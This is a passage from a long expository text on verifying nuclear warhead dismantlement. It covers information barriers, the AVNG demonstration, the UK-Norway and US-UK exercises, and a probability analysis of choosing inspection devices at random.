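The builders had no reason to make the modes differ, but the modes did differ, and an inspector watching from outside could not have told accidental faults like these from a hidden switch. Langner and colleagues do not say what caused the faults, and the prototypes may not have separated measurement from security as strictly as the AVNG later did. The episode therefore does not refute the claim about the AVNG, but it is a good reason to test each finished machine many times in both modes before accepting a diagram of separate boxes as proof that the modes behave identically.

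MacArthur had added reliability over a system's intended lifetime to the two usual requirements, protecting secrets and convincing the inspector. He wrote that engineers had thoroughly studied reliability together with secrecy, and reliability together with credible results, but not all three at once. The secure-mode faults illustrate the difficulty, because keeping a system reliable depends on finding its faults, and the means of finding them could leak secrets.

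As a compromise, Langner and colleagues proposed that when the machine detected a failure in secure mode, it would send an error code to a display that only the host could see. The code would pass through a data barrier, to assure the inspector that the host was not tampering with the system while reading it. This would protect the host's secrets, but the inspector would see only that the machine was not working. He would have to accept the host's explanation, including any claim that a fault had spoiled a measurement the host didn't like. The host might then need to repair the machine, and Kouzes and Fuller note that the inspector may have to authenticate it again after a repair.

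The specialists working on the prototypes needed many different reference materials to build confidence in such a complex system, and could not easily get them. They concluded that they should have used simulations more, and that simulations would matter even more for machines in the field, where no representative material might exist at all.

### Why the Initiative ended

Shea writes that by November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model verification agreement. For its first use, the parties had in mind storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. In September 2002 the two governments announced that the work was complete, and the Initiative ended without any state having placed material under it.

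The reasons were mainly political. The new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme agreed at the 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included support for the Initiative, and the Putin government showed less interest than its predecessor. A separate American–Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium, concluded in 2000, had already drawn attention away from the Initiative. Cliff and colleagues add that the United States wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA also tried and failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement.

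In 2002 the parties had two prototypes with unexplained faults and a specification for a machine that had not yet been built. The working group's final report nevertheless found "no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from undertaking a verification mission", a stronger conclusion than their work had demonstrated. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative and was well placed to judge, quotes the finding approvingly. Cliff and colleagues also quote it, but they list equipment authentication among the questions the Initiative left open.

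The working group had considered two arrangements for authentication. If the IAEA supplied the machines, each state would have to examine them before letting them near its plutonium, which might take 18 months. Mayhew adds that a state which rejected a machine might not explain why or return it. If the states built several identical copies, the IAEA could take a sample of the machines away to examine and keep the others under seal. The group thought this more workable. According to Mayhew, it also agreed that all three parties should take part in designing, manufacturing, testing and authenticating the equipment, but the Initiative ended before they could do so.

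The parties had not settled what would happen if a container failed. A red lamp might mean a false declaration, a faulty machine or a borderline item, and they had no agreed way to determine which it was or to decide the status of the containers already accepted. They also disagreed about when plutonium became so hard to recover that monitoring could stop. They had no official cost estimate, though Shea told Mayhew of an unofficial one of 10 million dollars a year.

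### The machine at Sarov

Work on the AVNG continued after the Initiative ended because the contract to build it was already in place. Razinkov and colleagues date the contract to 30 November 2001. The United States paid, and VNIIEF did the work with support from Los Alamos and Livermore. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, describes frequent contact between the two sides, but also long delays and high staff turnover, which he blames partly on budgets and policy makers. An early version of the control electronics had more than a hundred signal lines and proved unreliable. VNIIEF replaced it with commercial modules that each do one well-documented job, which also made the design easier for an outsider to follow.

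The reference materials needed a separate contract. VNIIEF received four plutonium sources, certified for mass and composition, that covered the range around the thresholds. The thresholds determine which lamps each source should light. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) records which sources the laboratory measured before American and Russian observers in June 2009.

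| Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Plutonium mass | Expected lamps (presence, ratio, mass) | Measurements at the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.5 kg | green, green, green | open mode, once |
| 0.07 | 1 kg | green, green, red | open mode, twice |
| 0.25 | 1 kg | green, red, red | open mode, twice; secure mode, once |
| 0.10 | 2 kg | on both thresholds | none recorded |

The AVNG was in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work, with Russian experts present to answer questions. They therefore had to authenticate the video as well as the AVNG. Each day they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and compared the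 times in their notes with the clock on the screen.

They also chose which source the operators would measure next at one point, and later or earlier asked for a calibration with the empty container in place of the one that held the calibration sources. That calibration failed, as it should have. The operators also measured a container of californium and europium, which emits neutrons and gamma rays but holds no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lamps were correct every time, and that in open mode the detailed results agreed with the known properties of each source.

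On the third day the operators tested the effect of the mode alone by measuring the same source in both modes. They measured the 1 kg source with the high ratio in open mode, then filled in the grooves on its container so that the sensors would treat it as classified. They took away the monitor, closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured the source again. The lamps showed the correct result. Because this source should fail two of the three attributes, the test would have exposed a machine that always showed green in secure mode. But the observers saw secure mode only once, and they never saw it produce three green lamps, the result most inspections would produce. A single measurement could easily miss intermittent faults like those that troubled the prototypes.

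The security system passed its tests too. The operators opened the door of the electronics room in secure mode, opened the detector during a measurement, pressed the emergency button, and switched off the power at the circuit breaker. Each time, the computers shut down in a controlled way and the machine turned itself off.

The demonstration used no weapon parts, so the observers did not see how the AVNG handles the items it was designed for. The measurements also did not include the source with a ratio of 0.10 and a mass of 2 kg, which would have shown how the machine behaves on a borderline item. Thron and colleagues list seven elements that gave the Americans confidence: joint design, documentation, the two modes, modular construction, tags and seals, the random choice of items, and the checks on the video. None of these involved taking the finished machine apart or testing it with a pulse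 simulator. Thron and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating such a system will generally not produce absolute confidence. Luke calls the joint measurements on plutonium standards a less than ideal way to authenticate the machine.

The Americans' knowledge of the design probably gave them more confidence in the AVNG than the lamps did. They had reviewed the machine at every stage for eight years, recognised all its components and had supplied much of its analysis software. The IAEA had helped to write the specification but did not know the finished machine as well. Mayhew writes that if anyone wanted to use the AVNG to verify reductions, the agency would have to authenticate it for itself.

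## The British exercises with Norway and the United States

The Americans who gained confidence in the AVNG came from a country that builds warheads. An inspector from a state without nuclear weapons would lack that background, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what a nuclear-weapon state may teach them. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could still help design a measuring device, use it inside a weapons site and trust the result.

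*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two countries for that year's review conference of the treaty, describes their project as the first attempt by a nuclear and a non-nuclear weapon state to collaborate in this field. The main British partner was the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds the country's warheads. Four Norwegian institutes took part, and VERTIC observed. The partners worked on an information barrier and on managed access, the procedures by which a host lets people without security clearance into a sensitive site.

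### One design, built twice

The partners agreed on a single design for the barrier, and each side built a prototype. As in the AVNG, a germanium detector records the gamma rays from a sealed container, a green or red light shows the result, and the system then deletes the data. This barrier checks only whether the container holds enough of the declared material. It runs on batteries and is light enough to carry around a site.

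The designers built the electronics from standard commercial components in separate modules so that an inspector could examine them. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then check the removed one thoroughly. After the measurement, the inspector could still examine every module except the one that processes the data. That module controls which light comes on, so a cheating host would benefit most from hiding a switch there. The inspector could look inside a processing module only before the measurement, and the one examined would not be the one used on the warhead.

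The first version of the information barrier tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope common in industry and medicine. Norway and the United Kingdom list this choice among the steps they took to avoid spreading weapons knowledge. Using cobalt instead of plutonium let Norwegian engineers write and test the software without learning anything about warheads.

Using cobalt instead of plutonium made the measurement much easier. Cobalt emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, and the software only had to confirm that both were present, whereas the AVNG had to compare two plutonium isotopes. The cobalt barrier could show that the partners could build a device together and operate it in the field, but not that the device would work on plutonium.

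### Torland and Luvania

The partners tested the barrier in a fictional scenario. The Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and invited the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to watch the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. Reversing their real roles reduced the risk of a leak, since the host had no real weapon secrets, and let each side see the problem from the other's position.

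According to a presentation by the UK-Norway Initiative, a dry run took place in November 2008, followed by a familiarisation visit in December, when the inspectors saw the mock-up weapons laboratory in Norway and negotiated terms. The full inspection took place in June 2009 and lasted several days. At agreed points in the dismantlement, Torland presented a sealed container that it said held the Odin's pit, the part that in a real bomb would contain the fissile material.

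The inspectors used the information barrier to check the container that was supposed to hold the pit, and it had to show green. They checked every other container with ordinary gamma and neutron monitors, which had to detect nothing. These monitors needed no barrier, since an empty container has no secrets. The inspectors used both gamma and neutron monitors because a host would find it harder to shield material against both. Containers that passed as empty could leave the building, and the inspectors sealed the one with the pit. They also swept the rooms for hidden sources beforehand and again at the end.

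Torland searched the inspectors with a metal detector and took away their phones and watches. It covered sensitive objects with shrouds and issued numbered notepads, which it collected and read afterwards. It also supplied all the equipment inside the high-security area, and its own staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched.

The seals gave the inspectors some independence under these rules. Torland supplied the seals, but the inspectors added glitter set at random in glue, a pattern that Torland could not reproduce. They photographed each seal when they applied it and again when they checked it. At their own station outside the secure area, they used their own software to compare the two images by switching quickly between them. Norway and the United Kingdom reported that this worked very well. However, the cameras presumably came from the host, so the comparison depended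 on a device that nobody had authenticated.

Sealing and supervision went less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. They could not seal tools under shrouds, which could have hidden a shielded container. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them had the chance to make unsupervised measurements.

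Torland, the host, reported that its security had not suffered. Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process and called the host's cooperation "exemplary". The barrier had shown green all four times it was used. Torland apparently never tried to cheat, so the exercise could not show how often Luvania would have caught it. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that both teams had high confidence despite obvious weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. They also note that hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the work, which may have affected both reports.

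Neither the information barrier nor the other measures could confirm that the object was an Odin in the first place. This is the initialization problem. Inspectors can follow an item from room to room, but the first measurement only shows that it is consistent with what the host has declared. Torland tried to address this with documents giving the bomb's serial number, dates and dimensions, but the host writes such documents, and they have limited value unless measurements support them.

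The host's declaration also limits what the barrier can test. For example, the barrier could not check for a minimum mass unless the host had first given some indication of the mass. The hosts found that answers harmless on their own could become sensitive when the inspectors combined them. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them.

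### When Britain played the host

In December 2010 the partners swapped roles, with Britain playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania. The Norwegians visited a real AWE site, though not one used for dismantling warheads. They had to get to know a building for receiving and storing weapons, and work out how they would seal containers and use a radiation detector with an information barrier there. The British team had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

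The visit went badly for the inspectors. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the working paper for the next review conference, reports that the host refused to hand over building plans and described the building ambiguously, which led to misunderstandings between the two sides about its purpose. The inspectors hoped that walking through it would make things clear, but they could not move freely enough to find the routes by which someone might remove material. Explosives and fire safety rules also cut their time and made it harder for them to talk to each other.

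The container was the biggest problem for the barrier. The host would not explain how it was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal on it would hold or how its walls would affect the radiation. They also knew too little about the room to be sure the host could not make the detector give a false result. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a fully trustworthy instrument would not have solved this, because an inspector who does not know what surrounds the detector cannot be sure what it is measuring.

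The host was eager in the successful 2009 exercise and passive in the later one that failed, but the exercises cannot establish that this caused the different outcomes, because the players, the site, the task and the host's instructions all changed too. Norway and the United Kingdom conclude that a cooperative host helps, but they put more weight on clear procedures agreed in advance, because a host's attitude can change. They also recommend that states ask why a piece of information is secret. A host could disclose some details of a building's security and then rearrange its guards, but it could not undo the disclosure of a warhead's design.

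### From cobalt to plutonium

Meanwhile, the partners adapted the barrier to test plutonium. The new version determines whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, which is the AVNG's isotopic test with the ratio inverted. In autumn 2012 the partners tried it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams with different ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, observed. They improved the calculation and in 2014 tested it again on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

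These tests allowed the partners to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory. The estimates are harder to use in an inspection because an instrument is more likely to make mistakes the closer the material is to the threshold. The partners knew the ratio of each laboratory sample, but the barrier hides the ratio of a warhead's plutonium, so an inspector can't work out how likely a mistake is for the item being inspected.

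Even a small error rate would make results hard to interpret. If the barrier wrongly showed red for one genuine item in a hundred, an inspector checking 100 genuine containers would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one red light. The inspector would then have to decide whether red meant an error or a fake, a question the Trilateral Initiative left open. Norway and the United Kingdom describe interpreting results from unknown items as the challenge that remained in 2015.

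The ratio doesn't measure quantity either. In 2010 the partners wanted to add a mass test, but the instrument they described in 2015 tested only the ratio. A small piece of weapons-grade plutonium has the same ratio as a whole pit, so a host who kept most of the plutonium could in principle still get a green light.

The partners also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code to investigate which version an inspector could authenticate more easily. Both versions carry out the same mathematical analysis. The Ada source code is easier to follow, but a program called a compiler translates it into the binary instructions that the processor runs. The inspector therefore also has to trust the compiler, which could insert something that was not in the source code. Assembly code corresponds closely to the processor's instructions, so there is less translation to worry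 about, but the inspector has far more lines to read.

The partners did not announce a winner in 2015, but promised detailed technical reports later that year. They stressed that the barrier was a research tool and that several factors would make it challenging to use in practice. Authentication was one of the main difficulties. Authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then maintaining chain of custody over it is elaborate and lengthy work. Every party must also be satisfied that the device does what the agreement requires "and nothing else". Laboratory work alone cannot settle this, because the risks depend partly on the inspection procedures.

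Their main answer was joint design, in which both sides would agree on a full specification before anyone builds the device. The specification would cover what data the device collects, how it analyses them, and how the hardware and software work. An inspector would then have much less unfamiliar machinery to understand, but would still not know whether a particular unit matches the specification after the host has had it.

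Norway and the United Kingdom ended their 2015 paper by describing verification as a system of many elements, each perhaps weak alone, that together could give all parties enough confidence. That is plausible if the elements fail for different reasons. In the 2009 exercise the host, Torland, supplied the seals, the monitors and the barrier and employed the people who operated them, so a dishonest Torland could have tampered with all of them at once. The inspectors' glitter was valuable partly because the host did not supply it.

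### Confidence and trust

After three exercises, the partners still could not say what "high confidence" meant, how inspectors gained or lost it, or how much was enough. In 2010 they had called for a way to measure confidence. From 2013 they worked with King's College London on student exercises designed as experiments. By April 2015 they had run six, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

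The organisers gave the students lectures, a briefing and clear rules, so that confusion about the game would not distort the results. They controlled the technical information available to the inspectors and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how these affected the inspectors' overall assessment. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and players' comments during the exercise.

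King's College London distinguishes confidence from trust, which the earlier exercises had conflated. Confidence is a judgement from evidence, while trust is a positive expectation about someone's motives. A state can trust another completely but have little ability to detect a change in its behaviour, or distrust it deeply but be confident of detecting one. Norway and the United Kingdom want verification to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust, and warn that familiarity may lead one side to mistake trust for confidence. The cheerful reports from June 2009 may be an example of this mistake.

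Familiarity still has some use, because an inspector who knows a site's routine may notice a departure from it. In the earlier exercises, inspectors gained confidence when they could isolate and track the declared items, when they understood how the site worked, and when the host tried to help. Ambiguous or inconsistent information reduced their confidence.

The analysis of the student data was still in progress in 2015. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), from AWE, King's College London and one of the Norwegian institutes, start *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* from the premise that the need to protect secrets is bound to constrain verification. The organisers could repeat the student exercise and change one factor at a time, which is a clear advantage over the government exercises. But the students had no country's security to protect, and a real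 inspector who is too trusting may have far more to lose.

### Two countries that could share their secrets

Britain had also been working with the United States since 2000. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, the two countries may exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so they could use their instruments on real warheads. If an experimental barrier leaked, the information went only to people allowed to have it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's weapons laboratories, published a joint report on the first 15 years of this work.

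Small matters easily affected confidence during the early visits. When American visitors toured the British warhead plant at Burghfield in 2002, minor issues at first escalated into disagreement and mistrust. The plant let selected staff answer questions freely after careful preparation, and this worked well. In 2006, staff at the American Pantex plant answered from a script to avoid revealing secrets, and the British visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real employees. Their confidence improved as they received more information.

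In a 2008 exercise on dismantling two warheads, a physicist from Livermore played the part of the information barrier, looking at the measurements and doing by hand what a device would have done. This let the players rehearse the procedures around a barrier, but it did not test whether inspectors could trust a machine to do the job, because the inspectors already trusted the physicist.

The largest exercise ran from 2010 to 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a negotiation between two invented nuclear powers, Avalonia, played by Britain, and Tachonia, played by the United States. The teams first agreed on equipment for measuring and tracking the items, then negotiated a protocol for using it. In November 2011 the Tachonian inspectors came to Burghfield to watch Avalonia take apart a warhead.

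The warhead was a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated high explosive. The two countries define dismantlement as separating the fissile material from the high explosive. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that one container leaving the room holds fissile material and no explosive, and that the other holds explosive and no fissile material. The inspector would also have to confirm that all the fissile material went into the first container, which is much harder. Measuring this directly would need technology that is not yet fully developed, so inspectors usually look for missing material everywhere else.

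The exercise teams built an enclosure inside the room. According to Tanner, Benz and colleagues (2014), in *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement*, it gave inspectors a controlled boundary around the work, with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation portals to provide evidence if anyone took material out. The walls also protected the host by hiding the sensitive steps from view. The teams agreed that the approach was effective but that the individual technologies needed more work.

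The exercise also revealed a weakness in an American instrument, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System. It determines the isotopic composition of plutonium and estimates a minimum mass of plutonium-239, but reports only whether the item matches the declaration. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the exercise demonstrated that the mass estimate depends crucially on specific assumptions about the object being measured. Specialists returned to the mock-up in 2013 to study the estimate's performance, which they could do because they had the object and were allowed to see the data. An inspector who saw only the instrument's yes or no would have had little chance of discovering a wrong assumption.

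### Who has to give reasons

The inspectors were supposed to authenticate their equipment during the exercise, which led to a dispute with the host. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Federation of American Scientists, 2016) quotes Hauck and Russell's account. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify certain authentication tasks or their recommendations on whether to use a piece of equipment. The host expected an equal stake in authentication, partly because badly handled tasks could wrongly lead to a finding that the treaty had not been verified.

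Each side acted on its own expectations, and the other took this as a bad sign. When the host asked to take part and to be given reasons, the inspectors found this "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors refused, the host became less confident that they sincerely wanted to cooperate. Confidence fell on both sides, although the two countries were close allies and nobody had found a fault in the equipment.

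There are good arguments for and against requiring an inspector to explain why he wants to examine a part. An explanation tells the host what the inspector suspects and, by implication, which parts he is less worried about. A dishonest host could use this to decide where to tamper. The inspector will also often have no evidence to offer, because a hidden switch causes no fault until it is used. If he had to show cause before each check, he might never be allowed the checks that matter most.

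The host argues that it has a stake in how the inspector authenticates equipment. A clumsy test may damage the instrument or make it fail, and the host would then be accused of cheating. Someone who handles the equipment could also add something to it, so the host needs to know what each task involves in order to certify the device again. The inspector can address much of this concern by agreeing to a list of permitted tasks in advance, without giving a reason for each one. That fits what the British and Norwegians learned about negotiating during an inspection, though their teams had negotiated a detailed protocol in 2011 and still quarrelled.

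Hosts, like inspectors, cannot always give their reasons. After the Norwegian exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that a host cannot always support its judgement of what is sensitive with explicit reasoning. Sometimes the explanation would reveal the secret. The host may therefore have to refuse an unexplained request without explaining the refusal, and each side's failure to explain looks the same as bad faith.

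Reciprocity may moderate inspectors' demands. If both countries reduce their arsenals, each will be host and inspector in turn, and a country that insists on its inspectors examining equipment alone will have to let the other side's inspectors do the same. Torland had no such protection, because Luvania had no weapons to inspect, and the Norwegian team thought this weakened its position slightly. The treaty in the American and British exercise was mutual, but the players carried out only one side of it.

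The two governments recorded an inherent conflict between preserving the host's certification and preserving the inspector's authentication of the same equipment. Their specialists had met in 2009 to discuss authentication and found several of the technologies less useful than they had expected. When they met again in 2014, they had specific examples from the exercise of what had and had not worked. They discussed joint development at length, and the two countries began designing a radiation portal monitor together, which they hoped both sides could certify and authenticate at the same time. By then, the Russian–American team at Sarov and the British and Norwegians had also arrived at joint design as a remedy.

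### What allies can learn by playing rivals

Britain's exercises with Norway and the United States each tested only part of the problem. Norway could not be shown real secrets, so the 2009 exercise used cobalt instead of fissile material, and the host had no real secrets to protect. The exercises with the United States could use fissile material and real warhead plants, but the inspectors had clearance, so a leak would have done no harm. Neither partnership required a state to protect its secrets from an inspector it feared, using a machine it thought the inspector might have altered.

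Surrogate materials were a good test of handling, because the peeling seals, the confusion among escorts and the difficulty of moving photographs between secure and open areas would have occurred with any object in the container. But cobalt could not test the claim that matters most to a warhead inspector, that a green light means the container holds weapons plutonium. The partners needed Dounreay to test that, and even there they already knew the samples' composition.

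The findings about people are harder to judge. Participants in an exercise may quarrel because its rules are unclear, and the American and British teams had different expectations that a treaty might have settled. Participants may also be more relaxed than real inspectors, because their careers and countries do not depend on the result. That makes the dispute over authentication more worrying. If allies with shared secrets and no reason to cheat lost confidence in each other over who had to explain a test, rival states would probably find it harder to keep theirs.

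High confidence at the end of an exercise is weaker evidence. The 2009 teams reported it while listing ways in which the host could have diverted material. Norway and the United Kingdom wondered whether a host would take the risk, since nobody could have predicted these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. That is a fair point about an opportunist, but a state that planned to cheat would have months to study the inspectors' procedures and create opportunities. High confidence would be strong evidence that inspectors can detect such cheating only if someone playing the host had tried it and the inspectors had not known whether he would.

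### Exercises with more countries

Britain and Norway had always wanted other states to join the work, partly because more countries would trust a verification system they had helped develop. At a workshop in London in December 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States agreed that equipment all parties could trust still needed major development.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which began in late 2014, took this much further. It brought together experts from 30 countries, according to *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) by Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre that hosted one of its exercises. They worked on procedures for the dismantlement itself until 2017, and then on procedures for the whole process around it until 2019. The participants walked through a dismantlement step by step and concluded that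 information barriers and other potentially applicable technologies offered a path that should make multilateral monitoring possible. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* adds that tough challenges remain. Showing that the steps fit together in a walkthrough does not establish that an inspector would be right to trust a particular barrier's results.

France and Germany held an exercise called NuDiVe at Jülich in September 2019, with participants from 11 countries. Inspectors applied their measures just before and just after the simulated dismantlement of a fictional state's warhead, looking for evidence that nobody had diverted fissile material. This approach avoids the most secret steps, but inspectors must rely heavily on the containers going in and coming out, and so on the equipment that measures them. The organisers repeated the exercise in 2022 and published the teams' reports and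 methods. The University of Hamburg, which hosts these documents, says the work took thousands of hours.

All this work is still preparation. States have dismantled warheads voluntarily but have never made a multilateral effort to verify the dismantlement, according to *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that supports the partnership.

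## Choosing devices at random so that both sides can trust them

The American and British teams argued over who could test the equipment and who had to explain the tests. Clearer rules might have prevented that, but would not have settled who handles the device last before it measures a warhead. The host wants a final private look to confirm that the device cannot leak secrets, and the inspector wants one to confirm that nobody has altered it. Whichever side looks first cannot know what the other did afterwards. The inspector cannot solve this last-access problem by examining the device after the measurement, because a device that has measured a secret item cannot go to his laboratory.

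Earlier treaties largely favored the host. Under START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission agreed that inspectors would provide one of each item of radiation equipment for the host to buy or examine. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules under New START. Inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it in their presence, and the host stored it between visits. Inspectors could accept this because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They checked it mostly by seeing whether it responded to a test source. An instrument that measures warheads directly would be more complex, and the host would have more to gain by altering it.

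### Who builds the device

The side that builds a device usually has it last. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a Los Alamos paper, compares the possible arrangements. Most IAEA safeguards are inspector-driven, meaning that the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. The American prototype demonstrated in 2000 was host-driven. The host designed, built and certified it, and the inspector would have had a chance to authenticate it, often a very limited one. Because the two sides "can't both have it last", as MacArthur and colleagues put it, neither arrangement suits a treaty on warheads.

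In joint development, the two sides go beyond the joint design that the British and Norwegians recommended. They also cooperate as far as they can on building and testing, and keep identical copies of the equipment. MacArthur's *Joint Development* (2011) drew on the AVNG, which he and his colleagues later said explored some of the issues but was not a true joint development. He found that design was the easiest stage to share because it is mostly discussion and documents. Building is harder to share. If one side supplies an instrument, the other can watch its manufacture, receive or build an identical copy, or choose parts at random. Joint development is also slow and expensive, and requires a lot of paperwork and travel.

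MacArthur thought joint development could answer "Could it work?" but not "Is it working?", and he warned that it might create a false sense of security. A shared design doesn't show whether the particular unit in front of the inspector is working.

### The six steps

Under the 2012 proposal, both sides develop the devices together, and the inspector randomly picks which of several identical devices to use and which to take apart.

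1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and one or more others to take home. The two sides keep any remaining copies under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspector examines the copies he took home in his own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use that copy to measure the declared item.

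The host has certified every copy the inspector could pick, and no copy that leaves the country has measured a warhead. The inspector can't privately examine the device in use, but he can take other copies to his own laboratory and run any test he wants, including destructive ones, without explaining it to the host. That would have removed much of the cause of the 2011 quarrel.

In 2001, Kouzes and Fuller called random selection "perhaps the most powerful" authentication tool, but noted that it never gives the inspector the last private access. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warned against treating it as a panacea. The inspector still has to examine the hardware and software just as thoroughly, though he can do it at home and with more time. He then also has to be sure that neither copy changes after the draw.

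The joint test in step 5 adds less confidence than it may seem to. Realistic test sources would contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium and belong to the host, and MacArthur and colleagues could hardly think of a way to put one in the machine without the host knowing which one it was. They knew of no comprehensive study of what tests a host might allow. The inspector's confidence therefore depends mainly on the random draw and the laboratory.

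The inspector also has to accept less certainty than the host. The host wants total confidence in certification, while under the usual American definition of authentication the inspector gets only "appropriate confidence". MacArthur and colleagues think that reciprocity and each side's power to veto a design reduce this imbalance. The veto is most useful before the treaty takes effect, because afterwards an inspector who refuses to use the device has no measurement.

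### What a random draw is worth

A short calculation shows how much confidence the draw can give. Suppose there are *N* copies and the host has secretly altered *k* of them. The inspector uses one copy, and his laboratory examines *m* others closely enough to find any alteration. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is altered and all the examined copies are sound.

The chance that the copy in use is altered is *k*/*N*. Of the *N* − 1 copies left, *N* − *k* are sound, and the *m* examined copies must all come from among these. If C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the host's chance of success is

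(*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*).

The table gives results for ten copies. The first figure in each cell is the chance that the host succeeds, and the second is the chance that the laboratory finds an altered copy. In the remaining cases, the copies used and examined are all sound, so neither happens.

| Altered copies | One copy examined | Four copies examined | Nine copies examined |
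|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 40% | 10% / 90% |
| 2 | 18% / 20% | 11% / 67% | 0% / 100% |
| 3 | 23% / 30% | 8% / 83% | 0% / 100% |
| 5 | 28% / 50% | 2% / 98% | 0% / 100% |

If the inspector examines one copy, the host does best by altering five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If he examines four, the host does best by altering two, and its chance falls to 11 per cent.

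A host that alters only one of *N* copies of the device succeeds whenever the inspector happens to use that copy. The laboratory cannot prevent this, because it never examines the copy he uses. The host's chance is therefore 1/*N*, however many of the other copies the inspector examines before the visit. With ten copies it is 10 per cent, even if he takes the other nine apart. To reduce it to 1 per cent, he would need 100 copies.

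Making more copies is not enough either. With 100 copies and only one examined, the host could alter half of them and still have about a 25 per cent chance that the inspector examines an unaltered copy and an altered one is used. The inspector has to increase both the number of copies and the number examined.

Examining more copies makes the laboratory more likely to find an altered one. If one copy in ten is altered, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent when the inspector examines one copy and 90 per cent when he examines nine. This matters most if the host can try repeatedly. Suppose each visit starts with a new set of copies, one of them altered, and the host decides what to put in the container only after the draw. If the inspector picks a sound copy, the host presents a genuine warhead and waits for the next visit. Eventually the inspector either uses an altered copy or examines one.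 If he examines *m* copies at each visit, the host's chance of succeeding before the laboratory exposes it is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 50 per cent for one copy and 20 per cent for four. The number of copies in each set does not affect this chance.

The inspector can remove this advantage by having the host seal the item in its container before the draw. A host that sealed in a dummy would then see a red lamp nine times out of ten. This helps only if the two sides have agreed what a red lamp means, and the parties to the Trilateral Initiative never did.

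### Keeping the chosen copy unchanged

These figures assume that nobody alters the chosen copy between the draw and the measurement. If the host can do that unnoticed, its success no longer depends on which copy is drawn, and the copies in the inspector's laboratory will show nothing wrong. A host with a 20 per cent chance of altering the device unnoticed has at least a 20 per cent chance of cheating successfully, however many copies exist.

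MacArthur and colleagues divide custody duties between the two sides. The host has to guard the device from certification until the inspection, or the certification lapses. The inspector has to keep track of the chosen copy from the draw until the inspection, and of the copies he takes home until they arrive. His task is harder because the chosen copy stays in a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues add that a large machine many miles from the border is particularly difficult to keep track of.

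Tolk recommended the best available tamper-indicating enclosures for devices that the inspector cannot examine after use. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes such an enclosure, a fully welded steel case that Sandia built for the processors of two American instruments. An inspector can scan the case in about ten minutes with eddy currents, small electric currents that a changing magnetic field sets up in metal. The pattern of the welds identifies the case, and comparing the scan with an earlier one reveals holes that the eye would miss. Sandia's engineers tested the method by drilling holes between about 1.5 and 5 mm wide and then plugging or welding them. They were still investigating why repeated scans varied.

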